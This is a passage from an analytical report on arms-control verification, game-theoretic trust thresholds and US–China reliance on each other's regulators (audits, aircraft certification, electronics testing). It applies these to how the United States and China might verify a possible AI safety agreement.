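The worst failure of arms control without inspections involved biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States on 25 November 1969. His scientific advisers had found them slow, unpredictable and of little use on a battlefield, and he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States began destroying its stocks in July 1971, with wide press coverage. It later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, and he accepted.

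Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill recount that the United States and the Soviet Union then took over the negotiations, weakened the British draft considerably, and saw the result partly as a step toward nuclear talks that mattered more to them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

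The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme in secret. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

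Satellites were little help in verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, because a plant that brews anthrax for weapons can look from above like one that makes vaccines. The convention also permits defensive research, which may use the same microbes. American openness did not reassure Moscow either. Sergei Rogov, who directed a leading Russian institute for the study of the United States, later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what the Americans did to prove them.

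Governments spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets at risk and still would not catch a determined cheat.

### Why inspection is so hard to agree

Coe and Vaynman think this kind of objection explains why arms control is so rare. Fear of cheating need not stop rivals from agreeing, because a country can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side look. If inspectors could go everywhere and reveal nothing except whether the country was keeping its promise, even bitter enemies could make a deal.

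Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it has no banned missiles also learn how well it is defended. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may therefore reveal enough to endanger the country that allows them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

They express it as a bargaining model, in which one state could arm secretly and another watches it. By avoiding an arms race or a war, the two save costs that they can share, and the state that might arm loses its share if it is caught. A deal can hold without inspections only if

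δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In this formula, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for restraint, G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts what happens a period later. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the deal does not need inspectors.

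Otherwise the state has to open itself up until τ is high enough. But the more it reveals, the better the other side would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if cheating can be caught with less openness than that.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet he obstructed inspectors. To be sure he had stopped, they needed to see his palaces and question staff in the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also ran his personal security. The CIA was trying to have him overthrown and had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

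Britain had a milder version of the problem between the world wars. It opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have shown the French how few weapons Britain had for defending France. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

The theory fits these cases well, but it relies on what officials said about the danger of inspection, and officials may have other reasons to keep inspectors out. In the INF talks, for example, the design of the inspections changed, but Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had been exaggerating the danger. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the espionage problem is important but thinks the first question is why adversaries negotiate at all. Some critics doubt that the United States should try. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths*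 (2026) argues that Americans expect rivals to keep agreements in good faith, and that this has predictably put the United States at a disadvantage for a century.

The trade-off eases when inspectors can answer one narrow question without learning much else, as they could with the sensor at the Soviet factory gate. It also eases when the thing to be checked is large, slow to build and kept away from other secrets. This is why Coe and Vaynman think it easier to ban the production of material for nuclear bombs, which takes place in a few big plants, than to ban the small workshops that turn the material into weapons. Better satellites help by making some inspections unnecessary, and a free press helps by leaving fewer secrets for inspectors to reveal. A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether a country was complying, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial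 and free of spies, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

Frontier AI has some of the features that make the trade-off severe. An inspector who enters a data centre to check one model may come close to its trained parameters, the developer's unpublished methods and perhaps military work on the same machines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the most advanced AI development. They make verification central to their plan because the two sides lack trust, but concede that it could leak sensitive information.

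### When rivals could do without inspectors

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor SALT I provided for inspections, but only the Convention had a member that hid a vast forbidden programme. The difference is partly explained by whether the other side could detect a breach, how much a country could gain by cheating, and how easily the other side could abandon its own restraint in response.

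| Agreement | Could the other side see a breach? | What would cheating gain? | Could the cheated side reverse course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Yes, at once | Very little | Yes, at once |
| 1991 tactical cuts | Only partly, since warheads are small and easy to store | Little, while both kept long-range weapons | Partly, since each side stored some weapons and destroyed others |
| SALT I | Yes, by satellite | A few more launchers among well over a thousand | Yes, on six months' notice |
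| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Little in American eyes, much in Soviet eyes | Only slowly, after the United States had destroyed its stocks |

The 1991 cuts show that an arrangement can do some good even if much of it is hard to verify, provided that both sides want it anyway. But it is risky for a government to rely on its own judgment of what the other would gain from cheating. Nixon's advisers saw little military value in biological weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to build a huge programme to develop them.

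Outsiders can check some promises about software more easily than others. If a Shanghai developer releases a model to the public, American testers can query it the same day, and if its weights are open they can download it. Outside testing could therefore partly check a promise not to release models with certain dangerous abilities, but not a promise about what the developer trains or uses in private. Scher and colleagues think monitors could track the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training needs, but they propose interviews and whistleblowers for checking research. Even a harmful act that everybody notices may be hard to trace. A warship that comes too close is easy to identify, but an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may leave no reliable sign of who sent it.

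The gains from cheating vary just as much. A government that hid an AI accident it had promised to report would mostly spare itself embarrassment. One that secretly broke a limit on its models' capabilities might gain a lasting military or economic lead. The reporting promise resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and two suspicious governments could risk it without inspectors. Each would want much better evidence that the other was obeying a capability limit.

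Some AI safety measures are easy to reverse. A government that shares safety warnings can stop sharing them, and a developer that has held back a model can release it, though it may have lost several months. Such measures are easy to try, but they may fail to impress the other side, as Gorbachev's halt to testing did in 1985. For this reason, Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to undo.

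But the other side's breach may be impossible to reverse. In the 1920s, a forbidden battleship took years to build, so rival navies had time to respond. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder than warships to limit without inspections, since they are not large physical objects that look different from civilian ones. Dangerous AI models are hard to limit for the same reason, and people can copy them far faster than they can build a warship. If the Shanghai developer promised to keep such a model private and then published its weights, Washington would see the breach immediately, but by then anyone could have a copy.

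## How much trust does an agreement need, and how far can checking replace it?

How much trust an agreement needs depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other was keeping its word. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, describes three situations. In a harmony game, each country does best by keeping the agreement whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each does best by keeping the agreement if the other keeps it and breaking it if the other cheats. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does best by cheating whatever the other does. Verdier saw recognition between securities regulators as a prisoner's dilemma.

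The payoffs below are illustrations, because nobody has measured what the United States or China would gain by cheating on an AI agreement.

### When safety pays regardless

A Shanghai developer that stops its model from teaching an amateur to grow viruses protects the people of Shanghai first. The Chinese government therefore has reason to want that safeguard even if American developers don't adopt it. Matt Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel" relies on precautions of this kind. Washington would not need to trust China's motives or threaten a penalty, but it would still want to know whether the developer was competent.

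Even a large sacrifice can still be worthwhile if governments are frightened enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all economically relevant work. In the model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states.

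The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Under the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause too.

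Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is growing, which would push states toward restraint. Most of their evidence is Western statements, polls and policies, so it is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing.

### When each side needs reassurance

Theorists also call the assurance game a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag. But Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a hunter who doesn't trust the others will still go for the rabbit, and that voicing this distrust makes the others more likely to leave too.

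In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A government may want only security, or it may want to expand at its rival's expense, and the rival cannot be sure which. A government that wants only security will cooperate if it thinks the other is likely enough to want the same. Trust in this sense is a probability, and how high it must be depends on the stakes.

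Suppose the United States values the possible results of an AI agreement like this:

| | China keeps the agreement | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps it** | 4 | s |
| **The United States cheats** | 3 | 2 |

The letter s stands for the result of keeping faith with a cheat. If Washington thinks China will keep the agreement with probability p, it can expect 4p + s(1 − p) from keeping it and 3p + 2(1 − p) from cheating. Keeping it is at least as good if

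p ≥ (2 − s)/(3 − s)

If s is 0, Washington needs to believe there is at least a 2/3 chance that China is acting in good faith. If s is −6, that chance must be at least 8/9. Washington needs more confidence in the second case because it has more to lose, even if China's intentions are the same.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, give the general form of this threshold as w/(w + b), where w is what a country loses by complying instead of cheating when the other country cheats, and b is what it gains by complying instead of cheating when the other country complies. In the example, w is 2 − s and b is 1.

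Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force driving states apart. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do.

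Estimates of s will vary just as much across AI agreements, from a small loss if one side fails to report an accident to a very large loss if it secretly breaks a capability limit.

Washington also has to judge more than good faith. If the answers to the four questions about the Shanghai report were independent, and Washington was 90 per cent confident of a yes to each, it could be only about 66 per cent confident that all four were yes. That is just short of the 2/3 it needs when s is 0.

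### What a warning is worth

Verification lowers the threshold by making it less harmful to be wrong about the other side. Suppose American checks have a probability d of detecting Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to drop its own restraint and get 2 instead of s. The expected result for the United States of complying while China cheats is then 2d + s(1 − d). With s at −6 and d at 0.75, this is 1.5 − 1.5, or 0. The threshold falls from 8/9 back to 2/3, even though China is no more trustworthy.

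The table shows how much trust is still needed as checking improves, for a loss of s = −6 and a far worse loss of s = −98.

| Chance of a timely warning | Trust needed if s = −6 | Trust needed if s = −98 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 75% | 67% | 96% |
| 90% | 44% | 91% |
| 99% | 7% | 50% |

Moderate checks are a good substitute for trust when a breach would be painful but survivable. But a government facing a breach that would be close to ruinous needs almost as much trust with checks that work nine times out of ten as it would with no checks.

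These figures assume that only the United States has checks. If China had equally good checks, the United States would also gain less by cheating, because China would often catch it. With s at −6 and both sides' checks at 75 per cent, the threshold would fall further, to about 53 per cent.

Jervis thinks inspection can ease mistrust when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later. He thinks splitting one large bargain into several small ones helps in a similar way, because a single betrayal then does little harm. The two governments could, for example, exchange incident reports for a year before either accepted a limit on its models.

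A warning is useful only if the victim can still act on it. If the breach is the release of a dangerous model's weights, the useful value of d is close to zero, however quickly Washington notices.

A government can also try to raise the other side's trust. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines costly signals, gestures that a government with bad intentions would be reluctant to make. They can work if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. In his later book, Kydd argues that Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West in the late 1980s by doing things an expansionist leader would not have done. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd predicted, though the players had far less at stake than governments do.

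### When only detection and penalties help

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, since each government would cheat an honest partner if it could get away with it, and each knows this about the other. Kydd sees no role for trust here, because cooperation rests on the fear of punishment.

Let g be what a country gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating brings an expected gain of (1 − d)g and an expected loss of dL. Keeping the agreement pays if

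d ≥ g/(g + L)

If the gain from a breach is 10 and the penalty is 40, checks need to catch only 20 per cent of breaches, compared with 50 per cent if the penalty is 10.

Verification can reduce the gain from cheating as well as raise the risk of being caught. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a well-designed verification agreement would make it harder for a cheating party to build a large lead. If early detection halved the gain to 5, a penalty of 10 would deter cheating with a detection rate of only 33 per cent.

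*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development of the kind proposed for the United States and China. In Gan's example, a government that secretly advances gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time, so a detection rate of about 32 per cent is enough to deter it. The only penalty is that the rival resumes development. The rival will carry out that threat only if the position it recovers is worth the added cost and danger of a race, and Gan's numbers are based on the assumption that it is.

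A detection rate of 32 per cent may be enough to deter a rational cheat, but one that goes ahead anyway would still succeed in its secret advance 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in his example would be willing to pay for. The deterrence threshold therefore gives little assurance to a government that is unsure how its rival weighs gains and penalties.

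Monitoring also has to find cheating sooner as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Checks that took ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow after a year. The agreement would remain worth its monitoring costs for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

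All these figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. He also counts only the resources monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of revealing secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider central to the problem.

Repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma less severe. Jervis notes that if the game continues indefinitely, each side has a reason not to cheat as long as the other doesn't. But a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace people in most economic and military tasks, might have a last round. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats AGI as a single event that ends the game. In its model, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of future punishment would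 weaken as AGI came closer.

### False alarms and disputed breaches

The formulas assume that an alarm always means cheating. Suppose instead that China cheats in one year out of ten, and that American checks catch 75 per cent of breaches but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of honest years. Over 200 years, the checks would produce 15 true alarms and 18 false ones. A government that responded to any alarm by abandoning the agreement would, more often than not, be punishing an honest partner.

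False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a country that keeps its word may be penalised anyway. If honest behaviour sets off an alarm with probability f, the detection rate needed rises to (g + fL)/(g + L). With a gain (g) of 10, a penalty (L) of 40 and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the required rate rises from 20 to 28 per cent. A heavier penalty allows weaker checks, but it also makes each mistake more harmful, and a country that fears wrongful punishment may refuse to sign.

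Even when both sides have the same facts, they may disagree about whether a breach has occurred. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that cooperation depends partly on whether states can distinguish it from defection. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over which missiles counted as "heavy". The United States and China would probably face a similar problem with AI, because they would have to agree on when a model gives "substantial" help with a biological weapon. If their laboratories reached opposite answers, each government might sincerely accuse the other of cheating.

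Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that misperceptions both sides can observe eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can keep them in conflict. A disputed test result that both governments can examine is therefore less dangerous than a secret US intelligence report, which China could not correct if it were wrong.

### Disagreement over which game it is

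The two governments may not agree on which game they are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that states care more about their lead over a rival than about absolute safety because defeat by the rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because racing itself raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

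Abraham and colleagues show that either view can be right. In the one-round version of their model, both countries suffer a shared harm if either rushes. Suppose rushing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and being first is worth 10 more than being second. Rushing alone is then worth 2 to that country, before subtracting the shared harm. If the harm is below 2, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, both countries can keep to a slower pace, but they can also get stuck in a race that neither wants.

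*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result using the probability that AI causes a global disaster. The race becomes a stag hunt once that probability passes 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50 per cent if the two are equally large. American and Chinese leaders with different estimates could therefore see the same agreement as different games.

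Officials can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

Acharya and Ramsay show how a small doubt about whether cheating would bring an advantage can destroy cooperation. In their model, each government receives slightly imperfect information about this. A government that sees clear signs of a prisoner's dilemma cheats. One that sees slightly more reassuring signs has to worry that its rival saw worse ones, so it cheats too. The same fear spreads to governments that see increasingly reassuring signs, until nobody cooperates, even if each government is certain that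 the other is trustworthy. Talks between the governments beforehand often fail to prevent this.

Checking might stop this chain of fear. In Acharya and Ramsay's simplest examples, cooperation collapses only if the trust needed is above one half. With s at −6, a chance of timely warning above 87.5 per cent would bring the trust needed below one half. But *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Real governments have more choices than these games allow. They can protest, ask for another inspection or suspend one part of an agreement, which gives them a chance to clear up a suspicion before either side abandons the whole agreement.

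## Have the United States and China ever relied on each other's regulators?

The United States and China have relied on each other's regulators in a few fields, usually while keeping some way to check. Three cases come closest to the choice Washington would face over the Shanghai report. American inspectors examine the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. The two countries' aviation agencies have procedures for using each other's aircraft approvals. Laboratories in China test most new electronic devices that the United States approves for sale, although American regulators have voted to stop accepting their results.

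### Auditing Chinese companies

A company that sells shares to the American public needs an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors review working papers from selected past audits, which record what the auditor examined and concluded.

According to the law firm Orrick (2022), Chinese authorities refused for more than a decade to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. They saw the inspections as an infringement of China's sovereignty and feared that the auditors' working papers might contain state secrets. A securities law in force since 2020 bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, and anyone from sending securities records abroad without official permission.

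Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government kept the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021, the PCAOB found that China was blocking its inspections. Orrick dates the change in China's position to April 2022, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead on-site inspections.

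On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed an agreement on inspections, known as the Statement of Protocol. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three conditions for complete access. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete working papers and could keep the information they needed. They could question anyone who had worked on the audits. The inspectors could read some confidential material, such as personal data, but not take it away.

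The CSRC emphasized different parts of the same agreement, saying that American inspectors receive the working papers through the Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials take part in the interviews. The two descriptions are compatible, since an official can sit in on an interview without choosing whom the inspectors question. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* reports that the parties have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check either description against it. The secrecy may have helped, since each government could tell its own public that it had conceded little.

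China also reduced what the inspectors might see. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would leave fewer sensitive audits subject to American inspection in later years.

The PCAOB then tested the agreement before declaring that it worked. Its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December the board concluded that the Chinese authorities "did not obstruct" its work (quoted in National Law Review) and withdrew its 2021 finding.

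When the PCAOB announced its finding of access, the board's chair stressed that it meant only that inspectors could do their work. In reports published in May 2023, the inspectors identified serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they reviewed and three of the four PwC audits, where the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Chinese companies still kept their listings, because the law made trading depend on whether American inspectors had access to the auditors and left the board to deal with bad audits through its ordinary disciplinary powers.

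The board reconsiders the finding every year and can reverse it at any time if China obstructs an inspection. In December 2022, Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

The arrangement was still working in October 2026. That month the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first head of the board to visit mainland China since the agreement took effect. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that continued full access was essential. Chinese regulators met Logothetis in Beijing on 14 October to discuss how to keep the cooperation going, according to Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026).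 But China Economic Review also reports that Washington has been scrutinising the agreement more closely.

### Approving aircraft

In aviation, China has relied on the United States far more than the United States has relied on China. Chinese airlines fly large fleets of Boeing aircraft that the FAA certified first. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) reviews the FAA's approval and issues its own without repeating all the work. It can also withhold approval. It cleared the 737 MAX to return to service only in December 2021, about a year after the FAA did.

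The FAA has approved Chinese aircraft too, but only small ones. It certified versions of the Harbin Y-12, a propeller aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, in 1995 and 2016. Certifying a jet airliner is a much harder test of a regulator. The first jet airliner that CAAC certified under modern rules, which closely follow the American ones, was the ARJ21. It is a regional jet with up to about 90 seats, made by the state-owned company COMAC.

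The FAA used the ARJ21 to find out whether CAAC could certify an airliner. American specialists followed the Chinese certification and assessed how CAAC's staff applied the rules, a process both agencies called a shadow review. The FDA later used a similar method when it watched European auditors examine medicine inspectorates. CAAC certified the ARJ21 in December 2014, and the aircraft began carrying passengers in China in 2016, but the FAA never approved it.

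This was partly because the FAA was assessing the regulator, and would still have had to decide on the aircraft separately even if it had judged CAAC favourably. CAAC was also learning how to certify a jet airliner while the FAA watched. By the time CAAC finished, the ARJ21 was years late, and COMAC probably had little commercial reason to pursue American buyers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration and the Civil Aviation Administration of China adopted implementation procedures for airworthiness under a 2005 aviation safety agreement. The procedures took effect in October 2017 and cover the design, production and continuing safety of aircraft and parts. On paper, each agency can draw on the other's findings, but the importing country's agency still issues its own certificate and can examine anything that concerns it.

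The FAA has not yet certified a Chinese airliner under these procedures. CAAC certified the C919, COMAC's competitor to the Boeing 737, in September 2022, and Chinese airlines have flown passengers on it since May 2023. EASA has been examining the aircraft, and in April 2025 its director estimated that European approval would take another three to six years.

Politics has affected the C919 as well. In 2025 Washington suspended licences to export the aircraft's engines for several weeks during a trade dispute unrelated to airworthiness. But European regulators, who were not party to that dispute, have also wanted years of evidence, so the lack of Western approval is weak evidence that politics alone has kept the aircraft out.

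### Testing phones and computers

Phones, computers and other devices that emit radio waves can interfere with one another, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires most of them to pass tests before sale in the United States. A laboratory measures the device and writes a report, which a separate certification body uses to decide whether to approve the device. The certification body sends the test data to the FCC and later retests samples of the products it has approved.

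The United States accepted reports from Chinese laboratories without a recognition agreement with China. It relied on accreditation, in which an independent body sends assessors to check a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and impartiality against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. National accreditation bodies examine one another under a worldwide arrangement, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accredited laboratories as equivalent. China's national accreditation service belongs to this arrangement. The system lets a government rely on a foreign laboratory while knowing little about the foreign government.

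However, the FCC did not rely on China's accreditation service. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an order adopted that April, explains that only three bodies could accredit laboratories in China, all of them American. They had to reassess each laboratory at least every two years. Certification bodies had to be in the United States or in a country with a recognition agreement, so nobody in China could give the final approval.

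According to the order, the FCC began recognising laboratories in countries without such agreements under a 2014 rule change. Testing then moved to where the factories were. In an April 2026 statement, the FCC complained that more than 75 per cent of testing had moved to countries without a reciprocal agreement. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reports that by 2025 Chinese laboratories were testing more than 82 per cent of newly approved devices. American laboratories tested about 4 per cent.

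The withdrawal began in May 2025, when the FCC (2025) adopted rules against laboratories owned or controlled by organisations it considered untrustworthy, including foreign adversary governments. A 10 per cent stake counted as ownership or control. In September the commission turned down four laboratories because they were Chinese state-owned enterprises, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Expands Deauthorization of State-Linked Testing Laboratories*. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain it. They included joint ventures in which the American company UL and the German company TÜV Rheinland had Chinese state-owned partners.

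On 30 April the FCC (2026) proposed to exclude all laboratories, whoever owned them, in countries that had no reciprocal agreement with the United States. It adopted the ban unanimously on 29 October, and the ban takes effect on 1 December 2028.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that test laboratories see confidential products months before they go on sale. He said the laboratories could steal designs, let insecure equipment into the country or disrupt communications networks, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). The April order adds that American laboratories must answer the FCC's questions under American law, while foreign companies in the approval system have sometimes evaded it. Officials also wanted American laboratories to receive equal treatment abroad.

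None of these reasons is about whether Chinese laboratories can measure radio waves. The April order calls for stronger penalties for fraudulent test reports, but those apply to laboratories everywhere. Under FCC rules, a laboratory counted as competent if it was accredited, but the order notes that accreditors do not consider national security or other questions of trustworthiness.

### China's objections

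Chinese critics say the FCC has treated laboratories as dangerous because of their nationality. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told Chi (2026), in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, that the commission had no specific evidence of violations. The criticism has some force. The April order cites how quickly Chinese phone makers imitated the iPhone X to illustrate the risk of stolen designs, but it does not connect a test laboratory to the copying. The imitations appeared after the phone had gone on sale, when competitors could have bought one.

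The charge of discrimination is harder to settle. The 2028 ban applies to all countries without a suitable agreement, and the FCC had also recognised accreditors for laboratories in India, Thailand and the Philippines. But China does most of the testing, and officials defended the ban largely by citing dangers from China.

The two governments also disagree about who refused reciprocity. The FCC says that most testing went to countries that "refuse any reciprocal agreement". China's commerce ministry says it repeatedly proposed negotiations on mutual recognition and that the United States responded very passively, according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a country can offer to negotiate on terms that the other would never accept. One American certification company had advised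 the FCC to seek an agreement with China first and to impose restrictions only if China refused.

China retaliated on 5 August 2026 by banning organisations and individuals on its territory from dealing with Compliance Testing LLC, an American company that it accused of helping the FCC. Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026) also reports the commerce ministry's complaint that the FCC keeps stretching the concept of national security. After the October vote, the ministry threatened further measures.

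China also has reason to object to the audit agreement. China let American officials inspect audit firms on its territory under threat of financial punishment. The CSRC says that each side may inspect and investigate audit firms in the other's territory, but China has little use for this right because hardly any American companies sell shares in mainland China. Equal rights would be more useful to China in an AI agreement, since both countries have frontier developers to inspect.

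### Why one arrangement lasted and another did not

The four questions about the Shanghai report show how differently these arrangements worked.

| | Audits | Aircraft | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the risk? | Yes, auditors have to meet American standards | Largely, because the two countries' rules are similar | Yes for interference, no for spying or sabotage |
| Is the assessor competent? | Often not, according to American inspectors | CAAC had little experience with jet airliners | Yes, according to American accreditors |
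| Is the report honest? | Inspectors read working papers and question staff | FAA specialists watched part of the process | Certification bodies review the data, but the FCC came to distrust the laboratories |
| Is the system in use the one assessed? | Each inspection concerns a past audit, so inspectors have to keep returning | Regulators also oversee production and design changes | Certification bodies retest samples |
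| Result | Access continuing in 2026 | No American approval of a Chinese airliner | Acceptance ends in December 2028 |

US leverage seems to have been decisive in getting China to accept audit inspections. China had refused them for more than a decade, but agreed within two years of a US law that threatened its companies' listings. The PCAOB's second *FACT SHEET* (December 2022) credits that law. The board had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports its account. The threat worked because China could end it by opening the audit files, and because Chinese companies wanted to keep raising money in New York.

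American regulators also had leverage over electronics, since manufacturers need FCC approval to sell in the United States, and American accreditors could visit the Chinese laboratories. Inspection and leverage were not enough to preserve recognition. The laboratories are losing it even though they satisfied their accreditors, whereas Chinese auditors did badly on competence and their clients still kept their listings.

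Political distrust explains much of this difference, but the type of risk also matters. An inspector who reads an auditor's working papers directly sees the work in doubt. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory's equipment gives accurate readings, but is unlikely to discover that an employee has sent a secret design to a competitor. Once American officials began to worry about espionage, more accreditation visits could not reassure them. China could have kept its laboratories in the system only through a reciprocal agreement, which the two governments never negotiated.

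The fear of stolen designs would matter less in the Shanghai case, because the laboratory there is testing a Chinese model and would see no American secrets, though Washington would still worry that it might pass a model that should fail. But if the laboratory tested an unreleased American model, it would have the kind of early access that Carr objected to. Beijing could raise the same objection if CAISI asked to test the Shanghai model before its release.

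The United States would also have less leverage over AI developers than it had over companies listed in New York. A developer does not need American permission to publish its model's weights. It might still want American customers or investors, but an American ban would not apply to many of the model's users.

The FCC's list of 23 organisations includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that also tests the safety of AI models and belongs to CnAISDA. If the United States accepted the institute's AI assessments, it would be relying on an organisation whose mobile phone measurements it already refuses to accept.

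## How did the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule rank countries by trust?

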